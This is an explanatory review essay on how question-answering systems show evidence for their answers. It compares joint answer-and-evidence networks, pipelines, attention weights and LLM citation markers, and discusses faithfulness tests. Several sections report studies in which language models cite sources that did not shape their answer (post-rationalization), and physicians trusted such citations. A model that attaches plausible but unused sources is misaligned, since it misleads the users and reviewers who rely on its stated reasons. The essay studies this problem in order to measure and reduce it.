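# Tracing the evidence behind answers: end-to-end neural networks and pipelined explanation systems in question answering

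## What it means to trace the evidence for an answer

Question answering over text is the task of answering a question, asked in ordinary language, from written material. The system receives the question and a context, which is the text it should work from. The context may be a paragraph, a drug leaflet, a company filing, or a handful of passages that the system has retrieved from a large collection. A component called the reader then produces the answer, either by copying a stretch of the context or by composing new text. Most readers today are large language models, which can often answer without any context by using parametric memory, the knowledge a model retains from training.

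Many systems show evidence next to the answer, such as a highlighted sentence, a quotation or a numbered citation. Evidence is a part of the context, or text made from it, that the system presents as support for its answer. Researchers use the term "rationale" for evidence or an explanation that a model outputs for its own prediction, whether the model copied it from the input or wrote it freely.

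The people who ask for evidence are mostly those who will be held responsible for a decision. Chen, Xiao and Liu (2022), in *Grow-and-Clip*, point out that doctors need the clues behind a diagnosis and that patients are unlikely to accept a treatment without them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology an assistant that links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians got 70.8% of the questions right on their own and 82.6% after seeing the assistant's answer and sources. The study had no condition with the answer alone, so its results can't show how much of the gain came from the sources.

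Lawyers need to trace the evidence for an answer because, since late 2022, courts have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves for citing authorities that do not exist or do not support the point at issue (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). The State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify the authorities they cite. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. In finance, analysts who sort money-laundering alerts need documentation they can defend, and *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) warns that one fabricated policy reference can invalidate an entire record.

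### End-to-end models and pipelines

An end-to-end model is a single network, trained as a whole, that maps a question and its context to an answer without having to derive the answer from an intermediate output. It may also highlight a sentence, but the highlight is an additional output that the model doesn't use to produce the answer.

A pipeline is a system of separate stages, each of which passes a readable output to the next. For example, *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) ran language models as financial analysts in four fixed stages: retrieve passages from company filings, extract the relevant lines, calculate, and write a short report with citations. The selector is the stage that chooses which text counts as evidence. The design is a bottleneck if the reader sees only the question and the selected evidence, not the full context. Other pipelines start from a finished answer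 and reduce the context to a short, readable text that supports it. This is called evidence distillation, and it is unrelated to the better-known "distillation" of a large model into a small one.

The difference between the two designs is one of degree, and the most common architecture of all sits in between. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches passages and a generator writes the answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under that name. One of their two versions computes the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as

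$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *z* ranges over the top few passages. The first factor is the probability that the retriever assigns to a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator assigns to the answer given the question and that passage. As in a pipeline, the passages are a readable output between two components. But Lewis and colleagues trained both components together on pairs of questions and answers, without labels for which passage to retrieve. Because the formula sums over passages, an answer can draw its probability from several of them at once and may have no single source.

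Beyond the retrieved passages, the generator provides no readable evidence for its answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A reader that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on these questions. Some of the correct answers may rest on clues in the passages and others on parametric memory, but users can't tell which from the answer alone.

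Pipelines also contain neural networks. The Grow-and-Clip algorithm of Chen and colleagues uses one neural model to pick out sentences and takes numerical weights from inside that model to decide which words belong together. Readers learn more about a system from where its readable outputs are, and what happens between them, than from whether its builders called it end-to-end or a pipeline.

### Five questions about one citation

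Take an invented blood thinner, Corvaban, and a leaflet with the title "Corvaban and surgery: the three-day rule". Below the title stand four sentences:

> Corvaban lowers the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Patients should take their last dose three days before major surgery. Before a tooth extraction, skipping one dose is enough. Most patients can restart the drug two days after an operation.

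A nurse asks how long before major surgery a patient should stop taking Corvaban. The system answers "three days" and cites the sentence about the last dose. We can ask five separate questions about that citation, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the next.

Provenance is the exact place in a source that a piece of evidence comes from, in this case the second sentence of a particular edition of the leaflet. Checking it is largely clerical work. Liu and colleagues distinguish five types of error in court filings, and four are arguably of this clerical kind: a case that does not exist, a case name that belongs to a different decision, a wrong page, and a quotation whose exact words do not appear in the decision.

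Their remaining type is a real case cited for a point it does not support. The same error can occur with the leaflet if the system answers "two days" and cites the sentence about restarting the drug. The quotation is exact and contains the number, but the sentence is about the time after the operation. The answer has provenance but lacks support, also called citation correctness, which requires that the evidence, read alone, justify the answer.

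Zhu and colleagues found a language model making this mistake. When asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing as the holding of one member firm, but the group held 2,854,645. A program that only searches the filing for the number would have accepted the answer. On questions like this about group totals, about 91% of the claims made by three current models matched the digits in their source, but fewer than half attached those digits to the right entity, quantity, period, unit and scope.

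The money-laundering study found a smaller gap. When the model had to cite from a fixed bundle of retrieved evidence, the validity of its citations rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but the support they gave rose only from 0.54 to 0.83. Users can often spot missing support by reading the cited evidence. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a system gives "Berlin" as Einstein's birthplace and shows a sentence about his moving there, so the user knows at once not to trust the answer.

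Reading the sentence does not help with the third question, whether the system used it. If the training data contained dozens of copies of the Corvaban leaflet, the model could produce "three days" from parametric memory and then attach the last-dose sentence because it fits. The sentence would be real and would justify the answer, but it would have played no part in producing it. Faithfulness holds when the evidence shown is what the system used to reach the answer, so it would fail here. Reaching an answer first and then attaching a source that appears to fit is called post-rationalization, a term that *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies to citations.

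Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. Causal influence is best treated separately from support, because a system can rely on a sentence that does not justify its answer. The model that answered "two days" may well have taken the figure from the restart sentence, in which case its citation correctly identified the source it used, but that source did not support the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a stranger case in law, where a model can invent a citation while its verdict follows the real authority.

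A model can print identical text whether it drew on a document or on memory, so the text from a single run can't show which it used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that one therefore has to look inside the model, but a second run with an altered passage also provides evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Across six open models of up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test kept the original value, and an automatic check for support did no better than chance at identifying those claims.

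The fourth question comes up when something has gone wrong. The patient bled during the operation, and three months later a review board wants to know what the system did. Suppose the system did use the last-dose sentence, so its citation was faithful. Nobody can show this, because the hospital has since replaced the leaflet, the vendor has updated the model, and nobody stored the passage that the retriever returned. The board lacks traceability, the ability to follow an answer back through recorded steps to its sources. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020), in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, written for the European Commission, defines traceability in the opposite direction, as the ability to track a data input forward through every stage to the decision, which also requires someone to keep records.

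Auditability also requires that an outsider be able to check, from the records, what each step received and produced. If the vendor's engineers can replay the run but the board has no access to their logs, the answer is traceable but the system is not auditable. Zhu and colleagues tested agents that logged the output of all four stages, so the researchers could look for the first stage where an error became visible.

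Suppose the system keeps perfect records of the leaflet's edition, the retrieved passage, the text that went into the reader, and the answer. The manufacturer then changes its advice to seven days, a pharmacist corrects the sentence about the last dose, and the system runs again. The log shows "seven days" going in and "three days" coming out. Every step is traceable, but the system fails at controllability, which means being able to change a stage or its output and get the corresponding change in the result.

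The answer may come from memory, or it may come from the leaflet's title, which still gives a three-day rule. Abbas and colleagues had this problem when they edited the bodies of the passages but not the titles. After they edited the titles too, the share of answers that seemed to come from memory fell by roughly half.

If an answer stays the same after the cited document is altered, this is therefore clear evidence that the document did not control the answer, but weaker evidence that the original citation was unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues accept that a faithful model may either change its statement or reach the same one from other evidence or from memory. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done the latter in some of the tests by Abbas and colleagues. It kept the original date in 4.6% of decided cases when they moved the date by two to five years, and in 16.3% when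 they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may well follow a passage when it is believable and rely on memory when it is not. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes documents instead of editing them and checks whether the answer or the citations change. It scores this separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the cited titles are the expected ones.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

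Most users will never run tests like these and will judge the evidence by whether it convinces them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible insofar as it convinces people, and faithful insofar as it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would be acting on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

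Human raters therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached any answer.

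The study by Chanda and colleagues shows how strongly plausible evidence influences physicians. In some cases, a physician had the right answer and the assistant then offered a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when none of the assistant's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did. That drop is very large, though the numbers are small, and other features of the questions may have contributed because the cases were grouped by the physicians' own ratings. The physicians were judging whether a source supported the answer, and they couldn't tell from the screen whether the assistant had used it.

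Jacovi and Goldberg add two warnings that apply to any comparison of designs. First, calling a system "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network connects one word to another, were treated as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will fail to match that process on some input, and no method could meet a standard of perfect faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

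### The claim for pipelines

In the *Grow-and-Clip* paper, Chen and colleagues argue for pipelines. They write that evidence extracted by earlier neural networks is "not traceable and user-friendly for explaining/supporting given answers" because those networks are end-to-end. Their own method is "built upon a pipelined principle", which they say makes the distilled evidence more controllable and traceable, and they list "each step is traceable" among its advantages.

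This complaint conflates several of the five questions. Its first half is too strong as a statement about provenance, because a network that marks the beginning and end of a supporting sentence gives its exact location, however the network was trained. Anyone who can read that sentence can also check whether it supports the answer. The complaint is fair if it concerns recorded steps, since such a network has only numerical activations between the question and the highlight, and a review board would learn very little from a log of those. "User-friendly" is a separate matter that belongs with plausibility.

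The second half needs the same care, because Grow-and-Clip takes as input an answer that another model has already produced. The traceable steps lead from the answer and the context to the evidence, so they show how the evidence was derived. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the evidence explains how the answer "was predicted", whether or not the answer is right. That is a claim about faithfulness, and no record of the distillation can establish it, because the answering model had produced the answer before the distillation began.

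The same distinction applies to controllability. Changing a stage of the algorithm can change the evidence, but not the answer. A pipeline that runs its selector before its reader offers more control, because it selects the evidence before it produces the answer, so a change to the evidence may also change the answer.

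## Models that predict the answer and its evidence together

Chen and colleagues criticised five earlier works for evidence that can't be traced. By their own description, one of these works analyses what knowledge science exam questions require, so the criticism fits it poorly. The criticism best fits two works from 2020, a network that answers questions and marks supporting sentences, and another with a memory whose contents its designers present as evidence. The first belongs to a family of models built for the HotpotQA dataset, where the joint prediction of answers and evidence is easiest to see.

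### Two outputs and one loss

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. Most were written to require facts from two paragraphs. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". One paragraph is about Mother Love Bone and its singer, Andrew Wood, and the other connects Wood to his former band, Malfunkshun. The workers also marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that determine the answer. In the easier of two test settings, a system receives the two paragraphs mixed with eight distracting ones and must return both the answer and the supporting facts.

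In the baseline model of Yang and colleagues, an encoder first turns the question and context into vectors. Its layers combine information across the text, so a word's vector also contains information from other sentences. Two smaller components, called heads, then use these vectors. The answer head scores words as the possible start or end of the answer. The evidence head takes the vectors at the first and last word of each sentence and estimates the probability that the sentence is a supporting fact.

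In its simplest form, training such a model means minimising a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{evidence}}$$

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\log p(a^{*} \mid H), \qquad L_{\text{evidence}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here *H* is the encoder's output, *a\** is the correct answer, *N* is the number of sentences, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the annotators marked sentence *i* and 0 otherwise, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability from the evidence head. The weight λ sets how much the evidence counts.

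The first term compares the predicted answer with the correct answer, and the second compares the predicted sentences with the annotators' sentences. No term compares the predicted answer with the predicted sentences. When the trained model runs, the answer head works from *H*, which covers the whole context, so changing the final list of supporting facts would not change the answer. Raising λ brings the predicted sentences closer to the annotators' choices, but the answer head still doesn't use the evidence head's selection.

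The shared encoder connects the two tasks during training. When Yang and colleagues removed the supporting-fact labels, their model's answer F1 fell from 58.3 to 56.2. (F1 combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 100, and here it measures the word overlap between the given and the correct answer.) The encoder evidently learned something useful for answering from the labels, but this doesn't show which sentences the network relies on for a particular question.

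The leaflet for Corvaban, the invented blood thinner, can show how far the two heads may drift apart. Suppose the context also contains the sentence "A hip replacement is major surgery" from a hospital list, and a nurse asks how long before a hip replacement a patient should stop the drug. The answer head gives the correct "three days" a probability of 0.90. The evidence head gives these probabilities, and the system displays every sentence above 0.5:

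| Sentence | Annotators' label | Probability | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hip replacement is major surgery | 1 | 0.90 | yes |
| Last dose three days before major surgery | 1 | 0.45 | no |
| The drug lowers the risk of stroke | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| Skip one dose before a tooth extraction | 0 | 0.10 | no |
| Restart two days after an operation | 0 | 0.10 | no |

The answer loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.105. The evidence loss is 0.233, well below the 0.693 that would result from giving every sentence a probability of 0.5. With λ = 1, the total is about 0.34. Yet the nurse sees "three days" next to a sentence about hip replacements that mentions no number of days.

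The official score for HotpotQA also rates this output highly. Yang and colleagues multiply the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, do the same for recall, and compute a joint F1 from the two products:

$$P = P_{\text{ans}}P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R = R_{\text{ans}}R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_1^{\text{joint}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The answer is perfect and the model displayed one of the two correct sentences, so *P* = 1, *R* = 0.5 and the joint F1 is 0.67. Their own baseline averaged 0.41 on the test set. A second model that answered "one dose" and displayed the sentence about tooth extractions would score zero, even though the nurse could see at once from that sentence that the model had applied the wrong rule.

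Even a perfect evidence score wouldn't show that the model used that evidence to answer. If the probability of the last-dose sentence rose to 0.95, the displayed evidence would be complete, but the answer head could still be taking "three days" from the leaflet's title.

Someone checking a model that predicts the answer and its evidence together can trace each supporting fact to an article and a sentence number, and judge whether the sentences support the answer. To find out whether the answer depended on those sentences, they have to delete sentences and rerun the model.

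### Tying the answer to the evidence

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, did this systematically. They first read outputs of the 2018 baseline and of Qi and colleagues' improved 2019 version. They found both "silent facts", which are sentences that a model uses but doesn't show, like the last-dose sentence above, and "unused facts", which are sentences that it shows even though they have no relation to its answer.

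They then proposed two scores that need no annotations. The fact-removal score, FARM, deletes up to *k* of the sentences that the model marked as relevant, in order of predicted relevance, and records the share of answers that change, *c*<sub>rel</sub>. It then does the same with sentences the model marked as irrelevant, which gives *c*<sub>irr</sub>. The answer-location score, LocA, uses the number of answers that lie inside the displayed evidence, *I*, the number that lie in other sentences, *O*, and the total, *A*:

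$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}, \qquad \text{LocA} = \frac{I/A}{1 + O/A}$$

Both range from 0 to 1, and higher values mean a tighter connection. FARM comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it intervenes on the text. But it assumes that the evidence isn't redundant, since a model that relied on two sentences stating the same fact would keep its answer if one were removed.

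By these measures, the joint models' answers often depended on the evidence they displayed. In the model by Qi and colleagues, removing up to four displayed sentences changed 77% of answers. But removing sentences the model had marked as irrelevant also changed 16%, and 11.6% of answers lay in a sentence the model didn't display, compared with 22.6% for the 2018 baseline.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. One of them, the Select & Forget architecture, encodes the context twice, once for choosing facts and once for answering. The model first chooses the facts, then sets the answering vectors of all other sentences to zero and passes what remains to the answer head.

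The other remedy leaves the architecture alone and adds a term to the loss:

$$J = p_a(1-p_e)\,c_1 + (1-p_a)\big[\,p_e\,c_2 + (1-p_e)\,c_3\,\big]$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the model's probability for the correct answer and *p<sub>e</sub>* is its probability for the annotated facts. A correct answer with the annotated evidence has no penalty, and the other three combinations have penalties *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>3</sub>.

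| Model (scores in %) | Answer F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA | Answers in undisplayed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2019 | 63.8 | 79.3 | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 11.6 |
| Select & Forget | 60.0 | 80.1 | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 1.5 |
| Added loss term | 63.6 | 75.6 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 | 6.9 |
| Both | 60.6 | 77.5 | 49.0 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 1.0 |

The added loss term, called the "answer-fact coupling regularizer", is weaker than its name suggests. A search over possible costs gave 4.96, 2.02 and 3.10. With these values, the derivative of *J* with respect to *p<sub>e</sub>* is −4.96*p<sub>a</sub>* − 1.08(1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*), which is negative for every value of *p<sub>a</sub>*. The term therefore always pushes the model towards the annotators' sentences, even when its answer is wrong and other sentences would explain the mistake. The term also made the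 model display more evidence, which raised recall from 85% to 93% but lowered precision from 78% to 67%. Longer evidence is more likely to contain the answer.

Select & Forget achieved its gains with evidence about as precise as before, while losing nearly four points of answer F1. However, the share of answers that LocA counts as neither inside nor outside rose from about 21% to 27%. These include answers taken from article titles, which can never be supporting facts, so an answer could still come from a title rather than from the displayed sentences.

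To test whether tighter coupling helps people, Schuff and colleagues recruited 40 participants and showed each of them 25 questions, with answers and evidence all from one of four sources: the model by Qi and colleagues, Select & Forget, the model with the added loss term, or the human annotations. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers dropped 12.1% of the responses because people had answered implausibly fast or slowly or already knew the answer.

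Compared with the group using the model by Qi and colleagues, the share of correct judgements was 10.8% higher with the added loss term and 9.2% higher with Select & Forget. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct was 6.4% lower with the added loss term and 9.3% lower with Select & Forget. People overestimated the accuracy of the model by Qi and colleagues by 2.9% and that of the model with the added loss term by 0.9%, and they underestimated that of Select & Forget by 6.4%. Each group had about ten people, so these differences are only suggestive.

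Joint F1 ranked the three models in the reverse order of how well people could judge their answers. FARM(4) and LocA both ranked the models by how rarely people accepted a wrong answer. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a perfect match isn't strong evidence for the new scores. The joint F1 result is still a concern because the public HotpotQA leaderboard ranks systems by that score.

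The Select & Forget model is partly a pipeline. Its selector runs before its answer head, which receives only what the selector kept, so changing the selection could change the answer. Chen and colleagues' criticism of end-to-end networks therefore applies less to Select & Forget than to the earlier HotpotQA models.

The model still differs from a bottleneck in two ways. The selector passes on vectors instead of text, so nobody can read what the answer head receives. The encoder also computed those vectors from the whole context, so the vector for the hip-replacement sentence may already contain a trace of "three days" from a sentence the model later discarded. In the removal test, deleting up to four sentences that the model had marked as irrelevant still changed 13.9% of its answers. This kind of leakage could explain the changes, or the deletions may have changed which facts the model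 selected.

### Evidence scores and human ratings

The doubts about joint F1 led Schuff, Adel and colleagues to run a larger study, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022). They took ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and added five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random facts. They asked 75 crowd workers, five per system, to rate 25 outputs each. The workers rated, among other things, whether the evidence helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the model reached that answer.

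Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. A statistical analysis then grouped the measures by how they vary together. It put the answer scores with the human ratings of correctness, and LocA with the human ratings of the evidence, although LocA's link to those ratings was weaker. It put Joint F1 with the other measures of overlap with the annotations, in a group that included no human ratings.

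The researchers also measured the correlation between joint F1 and the human ratings among systems submitted within the same twelve months, moving this window forward in time. The correlation fell from moderately positive to weak, and for some ratings it became negative. They read this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. The mechanism seems plausible to me, but there were ten systems spread over several years, so each window contains few of them.

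The study assumed that the explanations were faithful. It shows that a high leaderboard score is a poor guide to what people find useful, but it gives no evidence about whether the leaderboard systems used the sentences they displayed. One participant did notice this problem, complaining that an explanation "doesn't really state how it came up with this answer".

### Memory and attention weights as evidence

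*Explain by Evidence* (Tran, Dam and colleagues, 2020), which describes the memory network on Chen and colleagues' list, uses "evidence" for memory cells that summarise the training data, not for sentences from the context. Its task is answer selection, in which a system must pick the correct answer to a question from several candidates. The network turns each pair of question and candidate into a vector *x* and compares it with a small number of memory cells *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>K</sub>*. During training, it finds the cell most similar to each example and blends the example into that cell.

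To judge a new pair, the network weights each cell by its similarity to *x*, adds up the weighted cells, and classifies the sum together with *x* itself:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(x \cdot e_k)}{\sum_j \exp(x \cdot e_j)}, \qquad s = \sum_k w_k e_k, \qquad P = \text{softmax}\big(W(s + x) + b\big)$$

The last formula matters for faithfulness because it adds *x* to the memory vector *s*, which lets the answer bypass the memory. The published accuracy suggests that much of the answer does bypass it, since removing the memory lowers the scores only slightly. On the dataset TrecQA, the best version of the network scored 0.961 for how highly it ranked correct answers, and a comparable language model without the memory scored 0.943. On WikiQA the scores were 0.936 and 0.920.

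The memory can be used to trace errors back to the training data. Tran and colleagues swapped 10% of the training labels and tested whether they could use errors on new questions to find the corrupted examples. For each error, they took the memory cell with the most weight and looked at the training examples in its group that were most similar to the question. On TrecQA, the most similar example was corrupted for 80% of the errors, compared with 19% for the model without the memory. On WikiQA, the figures were 51% and 20%.

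This helps someone cleaning a dataset trace an answer to a group of training examples that probably influenced it. However, the cells themselves are blends that nobody can read, and a corrupted neighbour may not have caused the error. The weights also don't show a nurse which sentence in the leaflet gave the answer.

The weights *w<sub>k</sub>* are a form of attention, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention explains anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention that recurrent networks gave each word with how sensitive the prediction was to that word. On questions about CNN news articles, the average correlation was only 0.20. They could also often find very different weights that gave practically the same prediction, so two incompatible highlights would "explain" one output equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019),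 in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention together with its other parts, so substituting outside weights breaks the link being tested, and that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one. Their own tests covered binary classification, not question answering. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes setting the dispute aside and using input saliency methods, which are designed to estimate how much each word contributes. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased small language models' attention to function words and punctuation by 16–24% and found almost no net effect on behaviour. Even if attention can provide an explanation,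 developers have to test a particular model's attention before showing it to users as evidence.

### Rationales written along with the answer

A generative model can also write its explanation out in ordinary language. Given a caption about a man leaning over a pickup truck and the claim that he is touching a truck, it might output "true" and add that leaning over a truck implies touching it. Such a model usually produces answer *a* and rationale *r* as one stretch of text, and the probability of that text splits in one of two ways:

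$$p(a, r \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a, r \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns either product into a sum of two losses, one for the answer and one for the rationale, much as in the HotpotQA models. In the first order, the model writes the answer before the rationale, so the text of the rationale cannot have influenced the answer. In the second, the answer can depend on the rationale, but the model still has the question and full context in *x* and may ignore the rationale. Only tests on the specific model can show whether its answer and rationale are linked.

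A free-text rationale is the easiest kind of evidence to read but the hardest to trace. A checker can follow the argument and compare it with the context, but the rationale doesn't point to specific sentences, and it may contain facts that the model drew from parametric memory or made up. Automatic scoring helps little with checking rationales, since in a study of visual question answering that Schuff and colleagues cite, the best of ten automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings of the explanations.

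### What remains in use

Researchers still use the HotpotQA labels, but no longer use most of the networks trained on them. Training on answers and supporting facts together does still appear sometimes. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which generates practice tasks for AI research agents, includes a HotpotQA task whose instructions call for a weighted sum of answer loss and supporting-fact loss. Other recent work applies the labels to a separate evidence selector. *LMMR* (2026) selects text for small language models and checks how much of the annotated evidence remains after selection. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) prompts a language model to score each sentence as a supporting fact, without asking it for the answer.

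General-purpose models can now produce both an answer and its evidence from a prompt. In *Compiled Memory*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The two models had answer F1 scores of 78.1 and 81.7, respectively, compared with 59.0 for the trained baseline of 2018. The baseline did better on supporting facts, scoring 66.6 compared with 60.0 for GPT-4o and 63.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

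The test questions weren't identical, and the baseline had learned from tens of thousands of examples which sentences annotators tend to mark, while a prompted model has to guess. The prompted model's lower score may therefore be due more to selecting sentences differently from the annotators than to choosing worse evidence. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual successor to the dataset, notes that a system may find a correct chain of sentences that the labels don't include.

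Memory networks like the one by Tran and colleagues seem to have had little influence on current question answering, but free-text rationales are widespread, since any chat model will answer and explain in one reply. Many of these models also insert citations as they write, so the joint design is probably more common now than when Chen and colleagues objected to it.

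## Citations written by language models, and whether the cited source was used

A chat model that cites sources as it writes produces each citation marker the same way as the rest of the answer, by predicting one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. It keeps no separate record of where each statement came from. Suppose the nurse's system has retrieved five numbered passages, and passage 1 is the Corvaban leaflet. The model has just written "Patients should stop Corvaban three days before major surgery". The next token could be a full stop, which would end the sentence, or an opening bracket, which would begin a citation. After an opening bracket, the model predicts a number and then the closing bracket.

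The probability of a whole marker *c*, made up of tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>n</sub>*, is the product of these steps:

$$p(c \mid x, s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, s, t_{<i})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, which contains the instructions, the question and all five passages, and *s* is the answer so far. *Citation Failure* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities to score how strongly a model cites a passage. Parametric memory affects every factor, because the network computes each one with weights learned in training.

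In this calculation, the number 1 can be the most probable token even if passage 1 did not contribute to *s*. It may be the most probable because the leaflet led the model to write "three days", or because the leaflet's words "three days" and "major surgery" match the finished sentence, wherever that sentence came from. The marker comes too late to have influenced the statement, but it remains unclear whether the passage influenced it.

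Other systems write the whole answer before searching for sources to attach to it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. For their experiment, they chose a model that cites from the passages it has just read, because its citations were more likely to be faithful.

### What the first measurement counted

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one that points to a retrieved document that both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Causal influence is harder to test than support, so they derived conditions that any faithful citation should meet. For example, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

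They tested this condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. For each question from Natural Questions, the model received five Wikipedia passages. It predicted which were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote an answer without citations, followed by a version with citations. The citations attach to short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the biggest penguin.

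The researchers added a cited phrase to the end of a different document and ran the model again. Adding "Emperor penguin", for example, gives a document no evidence about which penguin is biggest. If the model then cited the altered document for that phrase, the researchers took this as a sign of post-rationalization.

| Document that received the phrase | Test cases | Share in which the model cited it |
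|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The 12% is a share of 936 cases, not all 1,344. The old phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers, and 936 is 70% of 1,344, so the researchers seem to have counted only the cases in which it reappeared. As a share of all 1,344 cases, the figure would be about 9%.

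The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". This figure is the highest of three rates and measures how often Command R+ cited a document doctored to attract a citation. It doesn't measure how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary answers, where no documents have been doctored. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so in some of these cases it may have kept the original citation and added the doctored document.

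### A rerun with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Their version, which they call a planting probe, has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of these sentences, choosing the four with the most characters. They append the words to a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence, and run the model again with the same instructions.
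3. A program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one, and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited one of the five passages in its context, an article about him that includes this fact. Another passage was the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, which mentions neither Ledger nor the film. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary, the model gave practically the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

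A raw count of such cases could be misleading, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control rate, for the same context without the planted words:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

In the researchers' main test, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four planted words restores the original context, and the model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer, in which the sentence did not cite that passage. The control requires new runs when the researchers first swap in a passage from an unrelated question. Without planted words, the models cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

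The control matters most when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers selected passages that the answer already cited. The raw rate of 79–90% is therefore less alarming than it looks. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in all 69 cases without the planted words and in 58 with them, so planting reduced citations by 15.9 percentage points. When only citations on the matching sentence count, planting increases them by 10.6 to 19.7 points across the four datasets. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations only for the planted phrase, so citations for other sentences don't necessarily inflate their 55%.

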